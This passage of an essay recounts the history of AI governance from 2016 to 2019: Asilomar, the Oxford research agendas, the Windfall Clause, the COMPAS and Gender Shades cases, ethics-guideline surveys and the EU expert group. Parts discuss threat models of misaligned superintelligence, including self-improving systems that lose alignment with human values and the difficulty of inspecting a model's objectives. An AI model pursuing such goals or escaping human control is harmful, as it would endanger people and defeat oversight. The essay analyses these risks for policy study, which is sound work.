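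The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. Participants voted on a list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Five concerned research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues. Many of the principles on ethics and values, such as those on safety, transparency, privacy and human control, would have fitted easily into the later European guidelines. Under the longer-term principles, developers should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, place strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves, and build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The principles were not binding, and no inspector checked whether laboratories followed them.

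Later that year Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, told an audience that bringing the leading laboratories together had been a tremendous achievement. He wanted to find principles that different communities could accept, then make them last by building them into institutions.

### Who paid for the field

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a global research programme, according to the institute's *January 2015 newsletter*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start, committed about $115 million between 2015 and 2020 to work on potential risks from advanced AI. That figure comes from the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study the university wrote to show the influence of its research.

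Part of Open Philanthropy's money went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which housed Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI wrote in its annual report for 2018 that the institute had received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. GovAI had five full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive said *Superintelligence* was one reason he had come to take the danger seriously. Bostrom's arguments thus helped persuade the donor that later funded Bostrom's institute. This is not improper, since donors usually support work they believe in, but it makes the field's growth weak evidence for its central claim. A few convinced donors could have produced the same growth whether or not the claim was true.

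### Twelve directions for policy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming this century, which they assumed without trying to prove. They declined to recommend a fixed policy because people disagree about how much equality, liberty or growth matters, and a plan based on one set of values would be of little use to people with different ones. The right plan also depends on whether the person carrying it out runs a government, a company or a charity.

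Bostrom and colleagues asked instead how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. Suppose someone gives economic equality a weight of X. In the circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, she should give it a weight of f_Y(X). If f_Y added 1, a libertarian with a weight of 2 would move to 3, and a socialist with a weight of 8 would move to 9. They would still disagree, but both would move in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues called this a "vector field", after the mathematical diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows a direction.

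The method works only if people with different values should move in similar ways. If every ideology needed its own rule, f would be just a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues also left out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, superintelligence might give two countries more reason to attack each other, but neither would welcome a general rule in favour of attacking.

They arrived at twelve demands:

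| Heading | Demand | Feature of superintelligence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence and spread its benefits soon | It could improve wealth and health enormously and fast |
| Efficiency | Develop safety techniques and make sure that people use them | The risk of destruction may not be very small |
| Efficiency | Be ready for drastic measures if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe | Countries could race, or someone could invent a cheap way to destroy humanity |
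| Efficiency | Limit chaos and conflict | Change could come faster than institutions can adapt |
| Allocation | Give everyone a share of the benefits | Everyone bears the risk, with or without consent |
| Allocation | Satisfy values that cost little and that few people oppose | A tiny share of the new wealth would pay for them |
| Allocation | Keep some continuity in who holds wealth and power | Ownership could become very concentrated or change hands abruptly, and nobody knows who would gain |
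| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that can feel | Such minds could be cheap, numerous and easy to overlook |
| Population | Coordinate decisions to create new beings | Digital minds could multiply almost instantly |
| Process | Govern with wisdom, technical understanding and fresh thinking | Familiar assumptions may stop being true |
| Process | Be able to decide and act quickly | Events could outrun treaty negotiations |
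| Process | Adapt laws and norms | AI could undermine principles such as consent |

The demand for drastic measures, which Bostrom and colleagues called "conditional stabilization", is the most contentious. If a superintelligence found a doomsday weapon that anyone could build cheaply, ordinary diplomacy could not stop every possible builder. Stopping them might require a single global authority, intensive surveillance of everyone, or the suppression of dangerous knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues wanted these measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. But somebody would have to prepare the powers in advance and decide when that condition was met, and a government with such powers would be tempted to decide that it was.

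Bostrom and colleagues argued for sharing the benefits of superintelligence using the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers expose her to that risk without asking her. Nobody could compensate her after a disaster, so fairness requires that she also gain if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues suggested extending this rule to other activities that put strangers at risk.

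They also thought generosity could become very cheap. Giving each of the world's 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion. That would be only 5% of world output if output reached about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how it is measured. In a world that rich, whether the owners of AI gave anything at all would matter much more than whether they gave 1% or 10%.

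The demands about population raise a problem for democracy. If digital minds could vote, one of them could make a million copies of itself and win an election. Citizens would have to deny votes to minds equivalent to their own, restrict the creation of new minds, or let people with enough money buy elections by paying for copies. Consent would also give people almost no protection if an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, so the law might recognise consent only from people who had their own AI adviser.

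The method is less neutral than it looks, because continuity appeals most to people who already have wealth or power. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average, leaving aside the disruption. More seriously, some of the arrows conflict. Policymakers should both hurry and be careful, but Bostrom and colleagues do not say how much danger a year's delay would have to prevent to be worthwhile. They note that someone who hopes superintelligence will arrive in time to save her own life has a special reason to hurry. A legislator deciding how fast AI may develop would still have to choose between people's values, which the method was supposed to avoid.

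### The questions in Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe's 2018 agenda consists mainly of questions for researchers, grouped into three clusters. Researchers who study the "technical landscape" ask what AI could do, how soon, and how much safety would cost. Those who study "AI politics" examine how companies, governments and the public compete. Those who study "ideal governance" work out what plan everyone might choose if they could cooperate. Dafoe compared the three to planning a city, where engineers need to know the price and strength of steel, developers and residents compete over a building site, and planners draw up a master plan. He acknowledged that the work on ideal governance was the least developed.

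He asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory realises a big push could give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. Its staff would not know which abilities would come first or how hard it would be to make them safe. He wanted researchers to work out beforehand what to tell the laboratory and the governments around it.

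The cost of safety matters a great deal in that situation, and Dafoe described three views of it. On the easy view, reliable precautions would add 1% to 10% to the cost of a system. On a middle view they would add 10% to 100%, and on the hard view they would cost more than the system itself. If safety is cheap, companies may pay for it unprompted or after a few accidents and lawsuits. If it is expensive and a small lead brings a large reward, ordinary regulation may not be enough. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe mentioned a conjecture that developers could make a finished system safe if they had time to test it as thoroughly as drug companies test a new medicine, but would find this almost impossible in a hurry. If that is right, a government could improve safety just by giving developers more time.

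Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Surveillance, lie detection, manipulation and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian regime very hard to remove.
- AI could lead to war between great powers, for example by rewarding whoever attacks first or by letting a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
- Superhuman systems that do not share human values could cause extinction or another permanent loss.
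- Competition could force people to give up what they care about, little by little, because anyone who refused would lose wealth and power.

Of the dangers in Dafoe's agenda, only the one from systems with the wrong values depends on misalignment. A dictator's surveillance system, for example, could work exactly as he intended. Solving the alignment problem would therefore leave much of the agenda unaddressed, and could make some of it more urgent, because AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a tyrant. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe compared controlling AI to the much older problem of controlling armies, corporations and political parties, which societies have never fully solved.

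Dafoe gave several reasons for concentrating on risks more than opportunities. Risks often need earlier preparation, companies have less incentive to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. He admitted that he chose extreme risks partly because of his audience, but he also made a moral argument in his 2017 talk. Most deaths in war come from a few enormous wars, so a scholar who wants to save lives should study those, even though small wars are far more common. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and he repeated Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶, but warned the audience not to take such numbers too seriously. The comparison with war is convincing for rare disasters that have happened before, but much weaker for one that never has, because there is no record from which to estimate its frequency.

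Citing a survey of AI researchers, Dafoe wrote that experts saw about a 10% chance within a decade (by 2028), and about 25% within two, of AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power as much as the nuclear or industrial revolution had. He explained in a footnote that the survey had asked about a higher bar, AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. Since AI could transform the world without reaching that level, the figures may have understated the chance of the event he described. He also warned that the respondents were not expert forecasters and that nobody knew whether their probabilities were reliable.

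Most of the same researchers gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. After the 2017 talk, the host asked Dafoe why people should not stop developing AI, given this risk. Dafoe answered that AI could help with almost any problem, including diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping it was politically infeasible.

### Agreements to avoid a race

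Since Dafoe did not think governments could stop AI, he looked for ways to keep them from racing. He expected countries to cooperate more readily if they had a strong common interest, trusted each other, agreed on what counted as compliance, could check it quickly and publicly, and had little to gain from cheating or to lose from being cheated. He thought the last three conditions looked hard to meet for AI. He was more hopeful about common interest, because governments might come to see a race as an existential danger, and about trust, because China and the West were on better terms than the rivals in earlier arms races. There is less reason for hope about trust now, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

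Checking is difficult partly because the same AI can have civilian and military uses. An inspector would also have to learn enough about a system to judge its safety without learning enough to help a rival copy it. Dafoe suggested studying whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that outsiders could inspect the objectives while the developer kept its methods secret. Today's leading models are hard to inspect this way because they have no separate component in which somebody could read their objectives.

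Dafoe described four kinds of international body, each more powerful than the one before. The weakest could set safety standards, which he considered almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A stronger one could also verify compliance and authorise countries to impose sanctions, somewhat as the World Trade Organization does. A third could enforce the rules itself. The most powerful would have a monopoly on developing dangerous AI, like the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed for nuclear technology in 1946 but never created. Each step would make cheating harder, but it would also make the body more dangerous if someone captured it. A global monopoly on advanced AI would be an ideal instrument for totalitarianism, one of the risks Dafoe had listed, so he urged great care over its design.

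### Proposals for laboratories

AI researchers normally published their methods for anyone to use. In a 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom argued that this spreads the benefits of AI but also helps slower developers to catch up, leaving the leader less time for precautions, the same danger that he, Armstrong and Shulman had found in their racing model. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. Dafoe also thought that leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading if a close race made catastrophe more likely. Both recognised that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see what a laboratory is doing.

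The Malicious Use report of 2018, which Miles Brundage led with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, gave a more immediate reason for caution. It grew out of a 2017 workshop and covered digital, physical and political attacks, such as automated hacking, drones that criminals repurpose as weapons, and targeted propaganda. A malicious person could carry out any of these attacks with an AI that follows instructions, so the AI need not be misaligned. Brundage and colleagues urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing and to explore ways of restricting access to the riskiest work. According to GovAI, more than 50 news outlets covered the report.

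OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, promised in its Charter of April 2018 to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. As an example of "close", the Charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the racing model, a believable promise not to overtake would let the leader be much more careful. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is, and a competitor has a strong incentive to doubt both judgments.

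O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford turned the idea of shared benefits into a contract in 2020, which they called the Windfall Clause. A company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became a substantial share of the world economy. In an illustrative schedule, it would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe:

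(1% × $0.9 trillion) + (20% × $1 trillion) = $209 billion

Dafoe's agenda contains the reasoning behind such a contract. While nobody knows who will become rich from AI, a promise to share the wealth costs little, so companies may agree to terms that a winner would later refuse. But when payment is due, a company that earns 2% of world output may be powerful enough to escape the contract, and it would have had years to move its profits elsewhere. The clause also covers only how benefits are shared and does nothing to prevent a disaster.

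### What governments did with the ideas

The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) judged that general AI was at least decades away and that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It argued that the best preparation was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research and watching for milestones. The report did not dismiss the danger outright, but it gave officials no reason to treat it differently from ordinary risks.

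President Obama took a similar position in an interview. Dafoe recalled in his talk that Obama hesitated when asked about superintelligence, then said his advisers did not seem to consider it a pressing concern. Dafoe took the hesitation as a sign that Obama had thought seriously about the issue. Dafoe may be right, but Obama's answer matched the policy, and Dafoe expected many people in government to dismiss the issue.

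In Britain, Oxford's researchers spoke directly to parliamentarians. The university's case study credits them with influence on three groups:

| Group | Oxford researcher | Recommendations that followed |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who testified in March 2016 | A standing Commission on AI to establish principles and advise on any regulation needed |
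| House of Lords Select Committee on AI | Bostrom, who testified in October 2017 | More funding for PhD places in AI, and a requirement that grant applicants show awareness of possible misuse |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI | Dafoe, whom the group quoted in October 2017 | Research or a forum on other countries' practices, and attention to both national and international issues |

Oxford wrote the case study for a national assessment that affects how much public money universities receive, so it had a strong incentive to claim influence. The case study's evidence is mostly that a researcher spoke and a recommendation followed. Committees hear from many witnesses, and most universities would have asked for more PhD places. More doctorates in AI could work against Bostrom's aims, since he wanted safety research to advance faster than capabilities and new students might work on either.

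The case study quotes Dafoe telling the all-party group that AI is both a national and an international issue, and the group's recommendations reflect that. It does not quote Bostrom's or Cotton-Barratt's testimony, so their influence is hard to measure, but the recommendations clearly differ from Oxford's published agendas. Bostrom and colleagues had written about emergency powers to stabilise the world, and Dafoe about international inspection and preventing races. The nearest equivalent in the case study is the Commons committee's idea that a commission might advise on regulatory limits to AI's "progression". None of the recommendations Oxford listed mentions superintelligence, misalignment or extinction. Ministers were also free to ignore the recommendations.

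Access to officials continued to grow. In 2018 Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, Bostrom attended a technology summit that President Macron convened, and another GovAI researcher travelled to China with a German government delegation. Influence on companies is easier to show. The University of Oxford records that its researchers contributed to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report led by OpenAI on how developers could let others verify their claims, and that OpenAI promised to adopt several of the recommendations.

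## Why policy turned to ethics principles and present harms, 2016 to 2019

The officials who set superintelligence aside in 2016 soon faced more immediate complaints about AI. Between May 2016 and March 2018, journalists and researchers published three cases that regulators could act on: a score that American courts used to predict crime, software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and a political consultancy's use of Facebook data.

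### A dispute about fairness in Florida

The company Northpointe sold COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 ProPublica journalists tested it for racial bias and described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

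The analysis covered 7,214 defendants with at least two years of records. It counted any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
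| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge of bias. It relied on predictive parity, meaning that a high score is right about equally often for both groups, as the last row shows.

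Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two kinds of fairness conflict. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV the share of people with higher scores who go on to do so. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

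Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the people a tool flags go on to reoffend and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. In Broward County, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, such a tool must wrongly flag about 45% of black non-reoffenders and 28% of white ones. Short of perfect prediction, no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides while the two groups' reoffending rates differed. A court could equalise the errors by setting a different threshold for each race, but then the same score would have different consequences for black and white defendants.

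Chouldechova stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. ProPublica made a similar point in its reply to Northpointe, quoting the view that a score might be unbiased from the judge's perspective and still biased from the defendant's. Choosing between the two measures is harder because the reoffending rates count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the racial gap in those rates comes from policing.

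Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in the data. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, and so kept 998 too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, along with the share of people with high scores who reoffended. The correction barely changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its accusation, because the false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend.

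### Faces and Facebook

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. They suspected that the usual test photographs concealed errors, since light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection and 86.2% of another. They built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels, using a six-point medical scale. The error rates were:

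| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's gender classifier was right about 94% of the time overall but wrong for one darker-skinned woman in five. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would not have guessed this. Poor photographs from African parliaments could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were of good quality. The pattern persisted, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women. Classifying gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, so these percentages do not show how often the police would identify the wrong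 suspect. But the method was cheap, and any regulator could copy it.

The third case had less to do with AI than people tend to think. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, made a Facebook personality quiz that also collected data about its users' friends. About 300,000 people took the quiz, and Facebook estimated that the quiz had gathered data on up to 87 million. In 2014, Kogan's company agreed to sell the results to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

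Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the consultancy had mostly used standard machine-learning software that anyone could download. The software's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for people in the training data, and some of the consultancy's staff doubted them. The regulator suspected the data had played some part in the 2016 American election, but concluded the consultancy could not have used it in the Brexit referendum.

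Regulators could prove one harm, the misuse of personal data, whether or not the advertising changed anyone's vote. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain. In the United States, the FTC (2019), the federal consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking a 2012 order by deceiving users about their privacy. The scandal also prompted attempts to pass new legislation in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook $5-billion settlement in Cambridge Analytica privacy case is approved by FTC* (2019).

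### What the principles contained

Companies and governments responded to such concerns largely by publishing principles. Google issued its own in June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised to avoid unfair bias, to be accountable to people, and not to build AI for weapons. Microsoft's principles were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Companies can easily withdraw such promises, as Google did when it dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

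Scholars soon began counting. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, collected 84 non-binding documents in 2019, leaving out laws and academic papers. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 prominent documents in 2020. The later review *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200, and its main percentages appear in Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI*. Their categories correspond roughly:

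| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | *Worldwide AI Ethics* (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 82.5% |
| Justice or fairness | 81% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 71% | 81% | 78% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 68.5% |

The differences between columns do not show a trend, because Fjeld and colleagues chose well-known documents and grouped related ideas under broad themes, which raises their percentages. Among the less popular principles, Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 14 of their 84 documents, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist who compared 22 guidelines, found accountability, privacy and fairness in about 80% of them.

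Counting how many documents mention a principle does not show whether they mean the same thing by it. Transparency, for example, could mean publishing a program's code or merely telling a customer that she is talking to a machine. Ienca and Vayena later reviewed 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and found that no principle appeared in all of them and that the documents disagreed sharply about what people should do in practice.

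These reviews have no main category for general AI, superintelligence or extinction. Some individual documents did cover these topics, including the Asilomar principles, which were in the samples. The Beijing AI Principles, published in May 2019 by a Chinese research academy with leading universities and companies, encouraged research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence. An early edition of the engineering association IEEE's ethics guidance had a chapter on the safety of such systems. The published percentages show that most writers organised their principles around other concerns, but they don't measure how common these passages were, because a reviewer could file any of them under "safety" or "avoiding harm".

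### Testing the explanations

Documented harms explain only part of this emphasis. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, attributes the field's focus on bias, privacy and explainability partly to the attention that academics and journalists gave these problems in the mid-2010s, citing ProPublica's investigation. Later scandals added pressure to a process already under way. Governments began publishing AI reports in 2016, before Gender Shades and before most people had heard of Cambridge Analytica.

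The harms themselves also do not explain why some received much more attention than others. Unfair error rates became a central topic, while few guidelines mentioned AI's environmental harms. Schiff argues that developers can more easily build software tools and statistical tests for bias, privacy and explainability than for inequality or damage to political life. On this account, regulators and engineers preferred to address harms they could measure.

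Most AI researchers were not leading the change. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers from AI, robotics and computing publications for words such as "ethics", "privacy" and "accountability". Even at its peak, the rate at leading AI and robotics conferences was only about 12 matches per 1,000 titles. The search understates interest because it left out "fairness", "discrimination", "transparency" and "safety". Still, it suggests that a small group of specialists, together with journalists, had influence out of proportion to their numbers.

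Another explanation is that the AI of the time was narrow. COMPAS produced a score and the face classifiers chose between two labels, so ministers had little reason to imagine either escaping human control. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of a leading AI society, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

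In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for *Superintelligence*'s impact, which was its explanation of why such a machine could be dangerous. A danger more than 25 years away can still deserve preparation, as governments accept when they plan for climate change. The survey is therefore a poor argument against the risk. It does offer a good explanation of why governments focused on present harms, since few politicians expect to be in office in 25 years. Consistent with this explanation, governments became much more interested in extinction after 2022, when general-purpose chatbots made a broadly capable machine seem more plausible.

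Existing law also helps to explain why privacy and discrimination were easier subjects than extinction. When the Facebook scandal broke, British and American regulators already had investigators, legal powers and a definition of the offence. No agency had any of these for a misaligned AI. Existing law fitted discrimination and due process less closely. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS in sentencing, provided they received written warnings about its limits. Existing law does not explain why organisations wrote so many voluntary principles about matters that laws already covered.

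Industry's preference for soft rules explains that better. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that policymakers often mentioned ethics guidelines and regulation together but made more progress on the guidelines, while regulation met caution or even resistance. They also cite a comparison of 112 documents in which Daniel Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more ethical topics than companies did, engaged more with law, and involved more people in the drafting. One would expect this pattern if companies wanted to keep control of the rules, a suspicion behind the charge of ethics washing.

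Industry's influence helps to explain why so many of the rules were voluntary, but much less about why they left out extinction. A company could just as easily have published voluntary principles about superintelligence, as OpenAI did in its Charter. Those might even have cost it less, because promises about a machine that nobody has built require no changes to current products. Governments and campaigners, who had no product to protect, also wrote about fairness and privacy.

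The last explanation, that people worried about extinction were reluctant to lobby, fits the evidence less well than a lack of specific proposals does. It has some support, since Yudkowsky preferred small projects and the 2015 open letter made no demands of governments. But Oxford's researchers testified to parliamentary committees, and in 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was an existential risk and urged them to regulate it early. The philosopher Don Howard replied in *Apocalyptomania* that Musk was wrong and complained that people rarely spelled out the argument in detail. Even a governor who agreed with Musk would have had no draft law to introduce, whereas a legislator worried about COMPAS could demand an audit.

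### Did governments change their minds?

The people who wrote the first agendas mostly did not write the principles, so the turn to principles was not mainly a change of opinion. Bostrom, Dafoe and their colleagues worked at a few institutes with sympathetic donors. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, and the rest came from universities, international organisations, professional bodies and others. The Future of Life Institute is an exception, since Asilomar places it in both groups. Oxford's researchers meanwhile continued to work on extreme risks.

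The idea of extinction had nevertheless reached governments. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced how press warnings between 2014 and 2018 by famous people who were experts in other fields influenced European, British and American policy documents. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he singled out the physicist Stephen Hawking and Musk. Ulnicane and colleagues note criticism that early official reports sometimes relied on these two men instead of AI experts.

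This kind of influence may explain why officials took up the topic without committing to it. They could quote Hawking in a report to draw attention to a danger, but the quotation gave civil servants no policy to implement. Galanos's complaint that experts were absent applies more to the public debate than to the research behind it, in which senior AI scientists such as Russell took part.

The European Parliament provides the clearest example of a retreat from existential risk. A May 2016 draft report on robotics warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people did not prepare, could threaten humanity's ability to ensure its own survival. The resolution Parliament adopted in February 2017 still said that AI could surpass human intellect "in the long-term" but dropped the warning about survival. The change came during drafting, when neither Parliament nor the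 White House had adopted any policy on extinction.

Governments had heard the warning about existential risk, and sometimes repeated it, but they had not based policy on it. They therefore mostly had no earlier agenda to abandon. Between 2016 and 2019, other people wrote about AI policy in greater numbers and with more evidence.

Governments in this period were more interested in competing for leadership in AI than in either extinction or ethics. Ulnicane and colleagues identify three recurring ways of presenting AI in policy documents: as a revolution, as a field of global competition and cooperation, and as a source of benefits and risks that governments must balance. China announced in 2017 that it intended to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Britain, France and the European Union soon declared that they would lead too, and by early 2020 at least 50 countries had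 a national AI strategy or were preparing one. Dafoe had warned about this kind of rivalry. The European Commission's plan of April 2018 put investment first, help for workers second, and ethics and law third, including a promise to draft ethics guidelines.

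## How the European expert group wrote its guidelines for trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 outsiders to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for anyone who builds or uses AI, and to make policy and investment recommendations to governments and EU institutions. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that nothing provoked as much discussion as the possible dangers of general AI and of machines that make their own moral judgments. The members were still debating these dangers in the last hour of their last meeting.

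### Who wrote them

So many sets of principles were in circulation that a company selling AI across the EU could not tell which ones to follow. The Commission wanted a single European text that a programmer could use, so it appointed a group from 28 countries that included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, companies, trade unions and consumer groups. The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. Smuha reports heavy criticism of this timetable, some of it from members.

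Critics also objected to the number of business representatives, who held about half the seats. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members for *No red lines* and counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics. Loi's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, in which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Swiss researchers responded to the draft, counted 24 members from business, 17 academics, 5 from civil society and 6 others.

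Some members worried about extreme risks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, was a member, and two of his colleagues advised the group, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities and became the group's best-known internal critic.

The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if that failed, and allowed any member to publish a dissent. Nobody did, although the members stated on the first page of the guidelines that they did not all agree with every sentence. Smuha defends the rule because it prevented any camp from imposing its views on the others. It also let each camp keep things out, since the easiest way to settle a dispute over a sentence is to soften or delete it. But business held about half the seats, so a vote would not obviously have produced stricter guidelines.

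### Asilomar by way of medical ethics

*Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, contained five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. The group took these from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi and his co-authors had collected nine principles from a Commission advisory body on ethics and 36 from other documents, including the Asilomar principles. They sorted these principles under four headings from medical ethics, then added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand an AI system and find out who is accountable for it.

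The expert group left the Asilomar provisions on existential risk and self-improving AI out of its principles. Under "do no harm", it wrote about physical, psychological, financial and social harm, discrimination, political polarisation, and damage to the environment and animals. Such a broad principle certainly covers human extinction too, but a developer looking there for guidance would not have found it mentioned.

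The members tried to derive practical advice from law in steps. For example, they started with the fundamental right to respect for human dignity and drew from it the principle of autonomy, which means that people should make their own choices. From autonomy they derived a more concrete "value", informed consent, which requires developers to tell people enough to decide whether to use a system. Loi and his co-authors argued that the members were relying on a safeguard they themselves thought was failing, since they wrote elsewhere in the draft that consumers "give consent without consideration" on the internet.

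### The passage on long-term dangers

At the end of their chapter on principles, the members listed five "critical concerns". Four were about uses of AI that people could already build or were trying to build: identifying people without their consent, systems that conceal that they are machines, governments scoring citizens' general conduct, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, was "potential longer-term concerns". The members said they disagreed about how concerning all five were, but they called section 5.5 "highly controversial" and asked the public for its views.

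The expert group wrote in section 5.5 that some developments might be very improbable but harmful enough to deserve attention. Its examples were artificial consciousness, machines that act on their own moral judgments, and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built them in. Nothing would guarantee that the system's goals stayed the same as it developed more powerful successors. The group did not mention extinction, and it recommended only keeping such possibilities in mind and spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

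Bostrom had worried that a capable agent would start with the wrong goals and protect them, whereas the expert group feared that a system might lose goals that were right at the start. Both could be true, because an agent may want to keep its goals and still fail to pass them on to its successors. If the group was right, a regulator would learn little about those successors from even a thorough inspection of the first system.

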